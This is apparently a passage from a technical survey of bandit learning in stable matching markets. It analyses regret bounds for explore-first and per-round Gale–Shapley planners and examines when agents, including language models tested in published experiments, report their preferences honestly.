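p2's regret grows tenfold across the rows, even though nothing about p2 changes. Almost all of that regret comes from the rotation, which suggests that h is larger than necessary here. At Δ = 0.1, the best h is about 1,440, which would reduce p2's regret to about 1,800. The theorem's h is larger because it has to work for any 1-sub-Gaussian noise and also guards against errors that are harmless in this market, such as p2's. Hosseini and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the chance of an unstable matching, which replaces the factor NK with the number of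 cases where an arm would drop its partner for another agent. Here NK is 4, but the only such case is that a2 would drop its partner for p1.

A lone learner also needs on the order of log T / Δ² samples to tell two arms apart, but each sample of the worse arm adds only Δ to its regret, so its regret scales with 1/Δ. Agent p2's regret grows by γ each time p1 samples a2, so it scales with γ/Δ².

Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound on p2's regret under any planner that matches both agents in each round and whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever p1's preferences are. For large T, p2's regret is at least about (2γ/Δ²) · log T, even if the planner sees all the rewards. To rule out that a2 is the better arm for p1, the planner must let p1 try a2 about (2/Δ²) · log T times, and each time p2 has to go without it. Under explore-then-commit with the best possible h, p2's regret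 is about twice this lower bound.

When Δ is tiny, p2 can lose a constant share of its reward. A lone learner who knows its gap can keep its regret to about √T however small the gap is, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal arms loses little reward. This bound does not hold for p2. If T = 100,000 and Δ = 1/√T, or about 0.003, p2's regret is more than 42,000 for every h. At the h that is best for p2, p1's regret is only about 134.

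### Why the planner needs to know Δ

The formula for h requires both T and Δ. Liu and colleagues accept that a planner may know T but think it implausible that the planner knows Δ, because Δ depends on preferences the agents have yet to learn.

A wrong guess of the gap can increase regret. If the true gap is 0.1 and T = 100,000, a planner who guesses 0.05 makes the rotation about three times as long as the correct gap would. If the guess is twice the true value, the rotation is too short, and regret grows faster than log T. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves for a lone learner with two arms that if h is only a fraction 1 − ε of (4/Δ²) · log T, regret grows at least about as fast as T^ε, ignoring logarithms. For large T, a guess of twice the true gap makes h about a quarter of that amount, so regret grows roughly like T^(3/4). In the two-agent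 market with T = 1,000,000 and a true gap of 0.05, planning for a gap of 0.1 gives p2 a regret of about 22,800, compared with about 11,500 for the correct gap.

A lone learner who does not know its gap usually falls back on setting h near T^(2/3). This works because the mistakes it is likely to make add little regret. Liu and colleagues note that the guarantee does not carry over to a market. For example, with T = 100,000, this h is about 2,154. If p1's gap is 0.01, p1 will be wrong 37% of the time. Its regret is then about 377, but p2's is about 37,700.

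The other remedy for a lone learner is to use the data to choose when to stop exploring. Garivier and colleagues describe a rule for two arms that samples them alternately and stops once their averages, after n samples of each, differ by more than √(4 log(T/(2n)) / n). With T = 100,000, this threshold is about 0.5 at n = 100 and 0.125 at n = 1,000. The learner will typically stop after about 1,400 samples of each arm if the true gap Δ is 0.1, but after only about 100 if it is 0.5. The rule keeps regret at the order of log T / Δ, even though the learner doesn't know Δ.

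The planner cannot apply this rule because it sees only rankings, not averages. Seeing the rewards would help even a planner that knew Δ. For a single learner who knows Δ, Garivier and colleagues show that stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough reduces regret from about 4 log T / Δ to about log T / Δ.

The agents do see their own rewards, so they could run such a test themselves and announce when they are sure. Later algorithms rely on signals like these, but the signals also let an agent influence how long everyone explores.

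### Why an honest report is best

With a fixed h, no agent has that influence. An agent's reports during the rotation don't change which arms it or its rivals get, so it cannot steer its own learning or exploit what the others learn. Only its final ranking counts, and the planner uses that ranking in a single run of agent-proposing Gale–Shapley.

By then the other agents' rankings depend only on their own rewards and how they choose to report. Some of these rankings may be wrong, and the agent does not know which, but the theorem of Dubins and Freedman holds for any rankings the others submit.

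The agent also has no reason to rank an arm higher just to learn more about it, because the matching is final and it can't use anything it learns afterwards. Ranking the arms by upper confidence bounds would produce the same list as ranking them by average reward, because the agent has h samples of every arm and so the confidence margins are all equal.

If "gain" means an agent's expected total reward over all T rounds, honest reporting is therefore best whatever the others report, which is a stronger property than incentive compatibility. An agent's ranking doesn't affect its reward from the rotation, and a false ranking can't raise its expected reward afterwards.

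The argument assumes that one agent's rewards carry no information about another agent's preferences. On a labour platform where all employers value the same skill, a worker whom other employers have passed over is probably worse than one employer's samples suggest. An employer that ranks workers only by its own averages ignores this and might do better with a different ranking.

The fixed rotation also makes no use of what agents already know. An employer that has worked with every worker before and is sure of its preferences still has to go through all hK rounds, trying workers it knows are unsuitable.

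## What regret follows if agents explore through the rankings they report?

An employer that already knows its preferences could use that knowledge if the planner acted on its ranking from the start. The second planner of Liu and colleagues does this by running agent-proposing Gale–Shapley on the reported rankings in every round. It has no exploration phase, so it does not have to choose h or know T or Δ.

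The agents explore by ranking the arms by UCB. After round t, an agent gives each arm the score

average reward from the arm + √(3 log t / (2n)),

where n is how often the agent has had that arm. An arm it has never had scores infinity. In the next round the agent reports the arms in order of their scores.

### The first five rounds

Take the three-agent market again, with rewards between 0 and 1 and these means:

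| Agent | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| p2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| p3 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

As before, a1 ranks the agents in the order p2, p3, p1; a2 ranks them p1, p2, p3; and a3 ranks them p3, p1, p2. Suppose that agents break ties in favour of the lower-numbered arm, and that their first rewards from a1, a2 and a3 are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for p1; 0.5, 1.0 and 0.3 for p2; and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for p3.

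| Round | p1 reports | p2 reports | p3 reports | p1, p2, p3 get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2, a3 | a1, a2, a3 | a1, a2, a3 | a2, a1, a3 |
| 2 | a1, a3, a2 | a2, a3, a1 | a1, a2, a3 | a3, a2, a1 |
| 3 | a1, a2, a3 | a3, a2, a1 | a2, a1, a3 | a1, a3, a2 |
| 4 | a1, a2, a3 | a2, a1, a3 | a1, a3, a2 | a2, a1, a3 |
| 5 | a1, a2, a3 | a2, a3, a1 | a1, a3, a2 | a2, a3, a1 |

In this example, every agent has tried every arm once after three rounds, because the infinite scores push untried arms up the rankings. This does not always happen, since an agent can rank an untried arm first in every round and lose it to a rival each time.

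In round 4 all the margins are equal, so the agents rank by their single rewards, and p3 wrongly puts a1 above a3. This produces the stable matching that is worst for the agents. Suppose p2 gets 0.7 from a1, which brings its average for a1 to 0.6. Its margin is 1.02 for a1, which it has been matched with twice, and 1.44 for a3, which it has been matched with once. So a3 scores 0.3 + 1.44 = 1.74 and a1 scores 0.6 + 1.02 = 1.62, and in round 5 p2 ranks a3 higher even though a3's average is half as large. The planner then matches p2 with a3, which leaves a1 free for p3.

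### Why unstable rounds are rare

An agent's pessimal regret rises only in rounds when it gets an arm worse than its pessimal match. By definition, that cannot happen in a stable matching, so we can bound the regret by counting the unstable rounds.

An unstable matching contains a blocking pair under the true preferences, meaning that some agent p is matched with an arm b, but p and another arm a would rather have each other. Liu and colleagues call (p, a, b) a *blocking triplet*. Gale–Shapley produced the matching from the reported rankings, so the matching is stable under those rankings. Arm a reports truthfully, so p must have wrongly ranked b above a. Since p is matched with b, it samples the arm it has overrated relative to a.

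This is the situation that makes UCB work for a lone learner. Let g be the true difference between p's mean rewards from a and b. Jordan and colleagues point out that b can score at least as high as a only if one of three things is true: the average for a is unusually low, the average for b is unusually high, or p has had b too few times to detect a difference of size g. The margin on b falls below g/2 once p has had it more than 6 log T / g² times, and every round in which (p, a, b) blocks the matching adds a sample of b. The other two events are so unlikely that they account for fewer than four rounds on average, however large T is. Allowing for rounding, the triplet therefore blocks the matching in at most

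5 + 6 log T / g²

rounds on average. The constants are right for rewards between 0 and 1. For the 1-sub-Gaussian noise in Liu and colleagues' model the same proof needs a margin twice as wide, which turns the 6 into 24 and leaves the rest of the argument as it is.

The second planner benefits from prior knowledge because an agent that knows its preferences and reports them never ranks b above a, and therefore never forms a blocking triplet.

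### Covers, and the regret bound

Many different matchings can give agent i a particular bad arm ℓ, and counting each of them separately would be wasteful, because one triplet may block several. Liu and colleagues define a *cover* as a set of triplets such that at least one of them blocks each matching in question. Their Theorem 5 is:

Pessimal stable regret of agent i ≤ sum, over the arms ℓ worse than its pessimal match, of d(i, ℓ) · C(i, ℓ)

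Here d(i, ℓ) is how much less agent i earns on average from ℓ than from its pessimal match. Each cover of the unstable matchings that give ℓ to agent i has a total, which is the sum of 5 + 6 log T / g² over the cover's triplets. C(i, ℓ) is the smallest of these totals.

In the three-agent market, p1's pessimal match is a2, so only a3 can cause it pessimal regret. Two matchings give it a3, and both are unstable:

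| p1, p2, p3 get | Blocking triplets |
|---|---|
| a3, a2, a1 | (p1, a2, a3) and (p3, a3, a1) |
| a3, a1, a2 | (p1, a2, a3), (p2, a2, a1) and (p3, a3, a2) |

The triplet (p1, a2, a3) blocks both, so it is a cover by itself. Its gap is 0.4. With T = 10,000, p1 gets a3 in at most about 350 rounds, so p1's regret is at most 0.4 × 350 = 140. The triplets (p3, a3, a1) and (p3, a3, a2) also form a cover, but p3's means for a3 and a1 differ by only 0.05, and the bound for that triplet alone is over 22,000 rounds. In the theorem, each agent's bound uses the cover that gives the lowest total.

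For a bound that fits every market, Liu and colleagues use all the triplets at once. The K arms have means at least Δ apart, where Δ is now the smallest gap between any agent's mean rewards from any two arms. For a given agent and arm a, the gaps to the worse arms are therefore at least Δ, 2Δ, 3Δ and so on, and the sum of 1/g² is at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/Δ², which is less than 2/Δ². There are NK choices of agent and arm, so their Corollary 9 follows:

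Pessimal stable regret of agent i ≤ (largest d(i, ℓ)) · (6NK² + 12NK log T / Δ²)

This bound is usually quoted as O(NK log T / Δ²), which gives the rate of growth but can be useless as an estimate. For p1 in the example, it comes to about 159,000 at T = 10,000, but the most p1 could lose is 4,000, by getting a3 in every round.

The proof also shows that the number of unstable rounds grows only like log T. Low regret alone would not show that the matchings are stable, because, as *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (2025) notes, a schedule of unstable matchings can sometimes give agents negative pessimal regret.

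### Whose gaps matter

The triplets in a cover may belong to other agents, so under this planner one agent's learning can still add to another's regret. In the two-agent market from the previous section, both arms prefer p1, which earns Δ more from a1 than from a2. Agent p2 earns γ from a2 and nothing from a1. The only unstable matching pairs p1 with a2 and p2 with a1, and its only blocking triplet is (p1, a1, a2). The bound on p2's regret is therefore γ · (5 + 6 log T / Δ²). Each round with this matching adds Δ to p1's regret and γ to p2's, so p2's regret is always γ/Δ times p1's.

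Liu and colleagues simulated this market with γ = 1 and normally distributed rewards of variance 1. They ran 400 rounds for each of several values of Δ, averaged the results over 100 trials, and found that regret was larger when Δ was smaller. The theorem is of little use over so few rounds, because even with its smaller published constants, its bound on p2's regret exceeds 400, the most p2 could lose, once Δ is below about 0.3.

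In some markets, the bound on an agent's regret depends only on its own gaps. Suppose that, for every i, agent p_i and arm a_i are each other's true first choice. The agent then gets a_i whenever it reports a_i first, and it can be matched with another arm ℓ only if it reports ℓ above a_i. One triplet, (p_i, a_i, ℓ), covers all the matchings that give it ℓ, and the bound becomes the sum of 5d(i, ℓ) + 6 log T / d(i, ℓ) over the other arms. This is exactly the guarantee for a lone UCB learner, so competition does not worsen the bound for these agents.

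Liu and colleagues also consider *global preferences*, where all agents rank the arms a1, a2, a3 and so on, and all arms rank the agents p1, p2, p3 and so on. The stable matching gives a_i to p_i. If p_i has a worse arm ℓ, then the i − 1 agents ranked above it cannot be holding all of the i best arms. At least one of those arms is free or has an agent that it likes less than p_i, so it forms a blocking pair with p_i. The i triplets made up of p_i, one of the i best arms and ℓ are therefore a cover, and this gives:

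Regret of p_i ≤ sum, over the arms ℓ worse than a_i, of i · (5d(i, ℓ) + 6 log T / d(i, ℓ))

For p1 this is again the bound for a lone learner. The factor i raises the bound for agents further down, but they also have fewer arms below their match. With equal numbers of agents and arms, the last agent has no arms below its match, so its bound is zero.

In the 20-agent simulation where the last agent had negative regret, agents explored through the rankings they reported. The simulation had 20 arms, normal rewards with variance 1, and a gap of 0.1 between consecutive arms. The top agent's regret, averaged over 50 trials, grew more slowly than T.

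The general bound of NK log T / Δ² is too pessimistic when all the arms rank the agents alike. Gale–Shapley then gives the top agent the arm it ranks first, the next agent its highest-ranked remaining arm, and so on. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* observes that this procedure is the same as its own algorithm with UCB, which it proves has regret of order N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ. With 5 agents, 100 arms and Δ = 0.1, the factor multiplying log T drops from 50,000 to 1,500, ignoring constants.

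### Why the guarantee covers only the pessimal match

Jordan and colleagues ask students why agents who report UCB rankings have a guarantee only against their pessimal match, when Gale–Shapley with known preferences gives every agent its optimal match. One reason is that the proof counts unstable rounds and does not distinguish one stable matching from another. But even a sharper proof could not give a guarantee against the optimal match, because p1 and p2 can have regret against it that grows in proportion to T.

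This happens in the three-agent market when p3 ranks a1 above a3 and the others report correctly. As in the earlier example, the chain of rejections moves p1 and p2 to their second choices and returns p3 to a3. Agent p3 loses nothing, while p1 and p2 each lose 0.3 per round compared with their optimal matches.

The matching is stable, so no triplet blocks it, and p3 keeps sampling a3 instead of the overrated a1. The margin on a3 shrinks while the margin on a1 grows slowly with log t, so p3's wrong ranking becomes more firmly fixed over time. *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Kong and Li, 2023) notes that a UCB estimate, "though optimistic, does not guarantee exploration". *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* likewise explains that an agent may keep giving an arm a high score without ever being matched with it.

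Liu and colleagues say that p3 never gets a1 again, which is true as long as p1 and p2 rank the arms correctly. But p1 and p2 are exploring too, and in round 5 above, p2 tried a3 and p3 got a1. Could rounds like this give p3 enough samples of a1 to correct its ranking?

The counting argument behind Theorem 5 suggests that p3 gets too few samples of a1 to tell it apart from a3. Both matchings that give a1 to p3 are unstable. If p1 has a3, (p1, a2, a3) blocks the matching, and if p2 has a3, (p2, a1, a3) does. Both of these gaps are 0.4, so p3 gets a1 in at most about 10 + 75 log T rounds on average, or about 700 when T is 10,000. After 700 samples, p3's margin on a1 is still 0.14, nearly three times the difference of 0.05 that it needs to detect. The margin stays near 0.14 for larger T because the number of samples and the square of the margin's numerator both grow like log T. By then p3 has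 had a3 thousands of times, so a3's score is close to its true mean of 0.9, while a1 scores about 0.99. p3 therefore ranks a1 above a3 even when its samples are typical. Agents p1 and p2 quickly learn that a3 is poor and stop trying it, which cuts off p3's access to a1 long before p3 can tell the two arms apart. If p3's own gap were much larger, the same few hundred samples could be enough.

Liu and colleagues simulated this market with the same pattern of gaps. Rewards were normally distributed with variance 1. The mean rewards of consecutive arms differed by 1 for p1 and p2, while those of a1 and a3 differed by only 0.05 for p3. Averaged over 100 trials, the optimal regret of p1 and p2 grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

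Adding randomness to the rankings does not solve the problem by itself. Thompson sampling, another standard method for a lone learner, ranks the arms by random draws from the agent's current beliefs about each mean. Kong, Yin and Li (2022), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, write that it fails on the three-agent market just as UCB does. They also give a market where it does worse, in which the planner lets the arms propose and p1's true ranking is a3, a2, a1. Whenever p1's draw for a2 falls below its draw for a1, and the other agents rank correctly, p1 gets a1, its worst arm. When the draws are in the right order, it gets a3. Either way it never samples a2, so its beliefs about a2 stay vague and the error keeps recurring with the same probability. p1's regret then grows in proportion to T even against its pessimal match. UCB avoids this because a rarely tried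 arm keeps a high score, so an agent can't go on underrating it.

The weaker guarantee matters only in markets with several stable matchings. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, note that the optimal and pessimal targets tend to coincide in many real markets. They cite random markets with unequal numbers on the two sides, where the stable matching is essentially unique. A labour platform with many more workers than employers could be like this, though real preferences are not random.

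### Choosing between the two planners

| | Explore first, then commit | Gale–Shapley in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Planner must know | T and Δ | Neither |
| Regret is low against | Optimal match | Pessimal match |
| Order of the bound | K log T / Δ² | NK log T / Δ² |
| Δ is the smallest gap between | An agent's optimal match and a worse arm | Any two arms for any agent |
| Agents' prior knowledge | Wasted during the rotation | Used from the first round |

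The bounds are not directly comparable because papers define Δ differently, as Kong and Li stress. The gap in the right-hand column can be much smaller because it includes differences between arms that an agent would never be matched with in a stable matching.

The optimal guarantee helps most over a long horizon. In the example market, the first planner needs to know p3's gap of 0.05. With 10,000 rounds, Liu and colleagues' formula for h gives a rotation of over 14,000 rounds, so the planner would never finish exploring, and p1 would lose a third of a unit per round on average. p1 does slightly better under the second planner, losing about 0.3 per round if it is stuck with a2. With 100,000 rounds, the first planner keeps p1's optimal regret below about 11,000, compared with nearly 30,000 under the second. With a million rounds, the figures are about 15,000 and 300,000.

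The first planner gets that advantage only if it knows Δ in advance. Kong and Li's later algorithm removes this requirement by having agents signal when they are confident of their rankings.

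## Can an agent gain by misreporting while the others learn?

An honest report is best when the planner explores first. If the planner instead runs Gale–Shapley in every round, a false ranking still can't get an agent a better arm in that round, but it may help the agent later by changing what the others learn and report.

Liu and colleagues asked how much one agent could gain by misreporting if all the others ranked arms by UCB. They proved that an agent with only one stable match can gain very little, and left open what happens when an agent has more than one.

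### How far can an agent rise above its best stable match?

In the version of the three-agent market where p3 truly prefers a1 to a3, the only stable matching gives a2 to p1, a1 to p2 and a3 to p3. Suppose p3 earns 0.7 on average from a1 and 0.6 from a3, while p1 and p2 each earn 0.9 from their favourite arm, 0.6 from their second choice and 0.2 from a3. Could p3 get a1 more often by submitting a series of false rankings?

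As in the previous section, p3 gets a1 only when p1 or p2 has ranked a3 too high, which happens in at most about 700 of 10,000 rounds on average. This limit comes from how p1 and p2 learn, so it holds whatever p3 reports. p3 earns 0.1 more per round from a1 than from a3, so it can gain at most about 70 in total over always getting its stable match.

Lemma 10 of Liu and colleagues makes the same argument for any market. Let ℓ be an arm that agent i likes better than its optimal match, and suppose all the other agents rank by UCB. Then, whatever i reports:

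Expected number of rounds in which i gets ℓ ≤ the smallest total of 5 + 6 log T / g² over any cover of the unstable matchings that give ℓ to i

As before, a cover is a set of blocking triplets, and g is the gap between the two arms in a triplet. The triplets must belong to agents other than i, because the count works only for agents who rank by UCB. (The published lemma does not state this restriction, but its proof relies on it.)

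Such a cover exists only if every matching that gives ℓ to i has a blocking pair involving some other agent. Suppose some matching had no such pair, so that i belonged to every blocking pair. A theorem of Abeledo and Rothblum shows how to turn an unstable matching into a stable one by matching blocking pairs in a suitable order. Liu and colleagues argue that i would never receive an arm worse than ℓ during this process. It would then end up in a stable matching with an arm better than its optimal match, which is impossible by definition.

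Proposition 11 follows by multiplying each count by the extra reward:

Optimal stable regret of agent i ≥ − (sum, over the arms ℓ that i prefers to its optimal match, of the extra mean reward from ℓ times the limit in Lemma 10)

No series of reports can therefore beat an agent's optimal match by more than the order of log T in total.

Suppose an agent has only one stable match. If it ranks arms honestly by UCB, its total expected reward over T rounds is at most order log T below what it would get from always having that match. If it lies, its total can be at most order log T above that amount. Lying therefore gains it at most order log T in total, and the gain per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. In this sense, ranking by UCB is incentive compatible for that agent, even if other agents in the market have several stable matches. In the original three-agent market, p3 is matched with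 a3 in both stable matchings, so the result covers p3 but not p1 or p2.

The bound can be loose when the other agents' arms are hard to tell apart. If p1 and p2 had gaps of 0.05 instead of 0.4, the bound on p3's rounds with a1 would be over 44,000, but the example has only 10,000 rounds.

*Two-sided Competing Matching Recommendation Markets With Quota and Complementary Preferences Constraints* (2023) extends the result to firms that hire several types of worker and rank them by Thompson sampling. The extension also requires a unique stable matching.

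Without a planner, an agent may gain much more. In their later paper on decentralised markets, Liu and colleagues give an example where p3 prefers a1 to its stable arm, a3. The agents choose arms themselves and follow a rule that helps them avoid conflicts. By choosing a bad arm in one round, p3 can trick p1 into not trying for a1 two rounds later, which gives p3 some chance of getting a1. The possible gains are large enough that the algorithm is not incentive compatible in general. With a planner, p1 does not have to guess where its rivals will go, so p3 loses this opportunity.

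### Helping a rival to correct its mistake

In the original three-agent market, p1 and p2 can get stuck with their pessimal matches when p3 overrates a1. Liu and colleagues left open whether an agent in this position could do much better by departing from UCB. No published answer seems to have appeared since, but the new working below suggests that the answer is yes.

The mean rewards are the same as in the previous section. Agent p1 earns 0.9 from a1, 0.6 from a2 and 0.2 from a3, and p2 earns the same with a1 and a2 swapped. Agent p3 earns 0.9 from a3, 0.85 from a1 and 0.2 from a2. Suppose p3 ranks a1 first by mistake and p1 reports the ranking a1, a3, a2, which puts its worst arm above its second choice.

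| Step | Proposals | What the arms do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 to a1, p2 to a2, p3 to a1 | a1 keeps p3 and rejects p1; a2 keeps p2 |
| 2 | p1 to a3 | a3 keeps p1, and the algorithm stops |

If p1 had reported honestly, it would have gone to a2 in the second step and displaced p2, which would then have taken a1 from p3. The false report prevents this, so p3 gets a1 and can learn its value. Meanwhile, p1 earns 0.2 per round instead of 0.6.

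Agent p1 can send the same false list in every round without knowing when p3 has corrected its ranking, because once p3 ranks a3 first, all three agents get their favourite arms.

Suppose everyone ranks by UCB for 10,000 rounds before p1 switches to the false list. If all the averages equal the true means, p3 has been matched with a1 about 150 times by then. It needs about 1,820 samples of a1 in total before its score for a1 falls to its score for a3. So p1 first has to accept a3 for about 1,700 rounds, losing 0.4 per round, or 680 in total. After that, p3 tries a1 only occasionally, and p1 gets a1 in most rounds. p1 recovers its early losses about 4,400 rounds after the switch.

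| Rounds since the switch | Rounds in which p1 gets a3 | Reward of p1 | Reward of p1 if it had stayed with a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 1,700 | 340 | 1,020 |
| 5,000 | 1,930 | 3,150 | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,690 | 16,100 | 12,000 |
| 100,000 | 4,260 | 87,000 | 60,000 |

These figures ignore chance, but a version of the counting argument gives a guarantee that does not. Suppose p1 sends the false list from the first round. If p2 ranks a2 above a1 and p3 ranks a3 above a1, the matching that gives all three agents their true favourites is stable under the reports, so p1 gets a1. When p1 misses a1, one of the other two must therefore have made a mistake:

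- If p2 ranks a1 above a2, it gets a1 or an arm it ranks even higher, because a1 never rejects p2. Either way, p2 samples an arm that it has overrated relative to a2.
- If p2 ranks a2 above a1 but p3 ranks a1 above a3, the matching of p1 with a3, p2 with a2 and p3 with a1 is stable under the reports. So p3 gets a1 or an arm it ranks even higher, and samples an arm that it has overrated relative to a3.

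There are four possible mistakes of this kind, two for each agent, and the limit of 5 + 6 log T / g² applies to each. The four limits sum to about 20 + 2,491 log T, so p1 misses a1 in at most about that many rounds on average. Over 100,000 rounds, p1 therefore expects to earn at least 69,900, compared with 60,000 from its pessimal match. In the long run, its lead over the pessimal match grows by nearly 0.3 per round.

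The lie also helps p2, which gets its favourite arm as soon as p1 switches. Agent p3 loses only 0.05 each time it tries a1. If the arms' rankings reflect real preferences, a1 and a2 are worse off, because each had its favourite agent before the switch.

Agent p2 could correct p3's mistake instead, by reporting a2, a3, a1. It would then get a3 whenever p3 tried a1, while p1 kept a2. Agents p1 and p2 would therefore each prefer that the other correct the mistake, and both might wait.

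### When honest exploration is enough

An honest p1 also sometimes sends the ranking a1, a3, a2, when UCB leads it to explore a3, and p2 explores a3 in the same way. In both cases, p3 gets a1 if it ranked a1 first. Lying helps p1 only if these honest visits to a3 are too rare to correct p3's ranking.

Over a long horizon, p1 and p2 each try a3 about 1.5 log T / 0.4² times, since each has a gap of 0.4 between a3 and its pessimal match. If g is p3's gap between a3 and a1, p3 needs about 1.5 log T / g² samples of a1 to rank the two correctly. Honest exploration provides enough samples if

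1/g² < 1/0.4² + 1/0.4²,

which means that g must be greater than about 0.28. In the example g is 0.05, and p3 gets only about one thirty-second of the samples it needs. If a1 were worth 0.5 to p3 instead of 0.85, g would be 0.4 and honest play would escape the trap by itself. By Proposition 11, lying could then gain p1 only the order of log T more.

The false list works because the planner reruns Gale–Shapley every round, so the matching improves as soon as p3 corrects its ranking. Markets without a planner may not recover so easily. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* gives a three-agent example in which one agent briefly misjudges its preferences and ends up with its worst arm. Interviews later correct its estimates, but it does not reapply to the arms that rejected it, because they have not changed whom they hire. The market stays in the matching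 that is worst for the agents, even though everyone now knows their true preferences.

### Could the arms manipulate what agents learn?

The arms in this model never act strategically, but a real worker could influence an employer's ranking by doing poor work. *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) studies participants who deliberately make themselves less attractive to some partners. Strategy-proofness does not address this behaviour because it concerns only how participants report their own preferences, and these participants do not misreport theirs.

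In the three-agent market, worker a1 likes employer p2 best but gets p1 when all the agents rank correctly. If a1 does badly for p1 and p3, both will move it to the bottom of their lists. Employers p1 and p2 then both propose to a2, which keeps p1, so a1 gets its favourite, p2.

Bailey proves that some arm can always gain like this when agents propose and there are at least two stable matchings. Agents can't gain by making themselves less attractive to arms. These results concern a single match with complete information. In the repeated model, a1 would have to keep pretending whenever p1 or p3 tried it again.

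### Do participants report honestly?

An agent in p1's position needs some insight to find the lie and patience to profit from it. Participants may also fail to follow the honest strategy even when it is best for them, though most of the evidence comes from single matches where participants know their own preferences.

People often misreport under Gale–Shapley. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, review laboratory experiments in which people on the proposing side could not gain by lying. About 72% reported honestly in an experiment by Chen and Sönmez, and between 45% and 55% did in one by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. A review of other experiments gives a range of 30% to 70%. Outside the laboratory, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, cite evidence that some applicants in the US programme that assigns doctors to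 hospitals submit rankings that are not in their interest.

People can misreport without being good at manipulation. Hoshino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Featherstone and Niederle on the "Boston" procedure, which makes each acceptance final immediately and so can reward lying. Many participants misreported, but they did not find the best lies even after repeated practice in a simple setting. The lie that helps p1 is harder to find, because it makes p1 worse off for more than a thousand rounds before p1 gains from it.

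AI language models report honestly more often than people do. Hoshino and colleagues had GPT-5.2 (with extended reasoning switched off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash play job seekers, students or parents in markets with five participants on each side. Each proposing participant knew everyone's preferences and submitted one ranking. The researchers ran 100 trials of each combination of procedure, setting, preferences and model. For Gale–Shapley, they reused the instructions from Cerrone and colleagues' experiment, which did not tell participants that honesty was best.

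| Procedure | Can lying pay? | Honest reports, people | Honest reports, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale–Shapley | No | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted Gale–Shapley | Sometimes | About 70% | 87% |
| Choosing in a random order | No | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The first two rows compare people and models on the same two sets of preferences. The efficiency-adjusted version gives up some stability to get proposers better matches. The last row is a looser comparison, because the people in those experiments had different instructions.

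Under the Boston procedure, the models often misreported their preferences, and those that did often got a better match than they would have if everyone had been honest. They also misreported where it could not help them. Under top trading cycles, a procedure in which participants exchange their priorities and cannot gain by lying, Gemini's rate of truthful reports was mostly between 70% and 90%. GPT-5.2 reported truthfully less often when the task was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same.

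The models' familiarity with the matching procedure may explain part of the result. Hoshino and colleagues found that the models sometimes named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither. A model trained on text about Gale–Shapley may repeat that honest reporting is best without working it out. Its training data would help less in a repeated market where the other agents are still learning.

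The wording of the instructions also matters. Zhu and colleagues tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, as students ranking four schools. They measured how many pairs of schools a student put in the wrong order:

| Addition to the instructions | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| An explanation that a rejection only sends the student to the next choice | 0.2% |
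| A prompt to consider what follows a first rejection | 7.8% |
| A prompt to consider what others expect the student to do | 9.1% |

Four schools make six pairs, so an error rate of 4.2% means about one wrong pair in every four rankings. At least three-quarters of the rankings were therefore fully honest. Error rates differed widely between models. The prompt about others' expectations raised Gemma 3's error rate from 2.6% to 14.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved slightly. Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5, but only in auctions, where the models bid almost exactly what the item was worth to them.

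In these experiments, thinking about rivals can only mislead a student, because an honest ranking is best whatever the others do. In the repeated market, thinking about rivals can help an agent, as it does for p1. A prompt that produces mistakes in a single match might therefore help an agent find a beneficial lie in a repeated one, but neither study tests this. Hoshino and colleagues note that their experiments leave out changing preferences and repeated participation.

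Even perfect honesty in such experiments would not show that agents satisfy the assumptions of Proposition 11, which requires the other agents to rank arms by UCB rather than by their average rewards. If p2 gets no reward from a1 on its first try and then ranks arms by their averages, it may place a1 last and never try it again. In the market where p3 truly prefers a1 to a3, p3 could then keep a1 in every round while reporting truthfully, and its gain over its stable match would grow in proportion to T.

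## Can a planner secure the best stable match without inviting stalling?

The explore-first planner keeps regret low against each agent's best stable match and gives no agent a reason to lie, but it must know the preference gap Δ in advance. In 2023, Kong and Li removed that requirement with explore-then-Gale–Shapley (ETGS). Agents rotate through the arms until every agent has announced that it knows its ranking, then run Gale–Shapley once. Each agent's optimal stable regret is of order K log T / Δ², the same as with a planner that knows Δ. But the length of exploration now depends on the agents' announcements, so an agent that prefers the rotation to its stable match can prolong exploration by continuing to announce that it is not ready.

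### When an agent knows enough

After n samples of an arm, an agent draws an interval around its average reward:

average reward ± √(6 log T / n)

If the interval for a1 lies entirely above the interval for a2, the agent concludes that it prefers a1. The probability that any agent's true mean ever falls outside its interval is at most 2NK/T, so these conclusions are almost always right.

An agent is ready once the intervals of its N best arms do not overlap one another and all lie above the intervals of the other arms. It does not have to rank the other arms, because Gale–Shapley never takes an agent below its Nth choice. An arm that has received a proposal always keeps one agent, so once N arms have received proposals, they hold all N agents and the algorithm stops. With 5 agents and 100 arms, each agent only needs to identify and rank its top five.

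Let w be the half-width √(6 log T / n). If the averages equal the true means, the intervals of two arms separate when 2w is less than the difference between the means. Let Δ be the smallest difference between any two of an agent's N + 1 best arms, across all agents. Separating two arms that differ by Δ then takes 24 log T / Δ² samples of each. In the worst case, each average is off by w toward the other, and separation takes four times as many samples.

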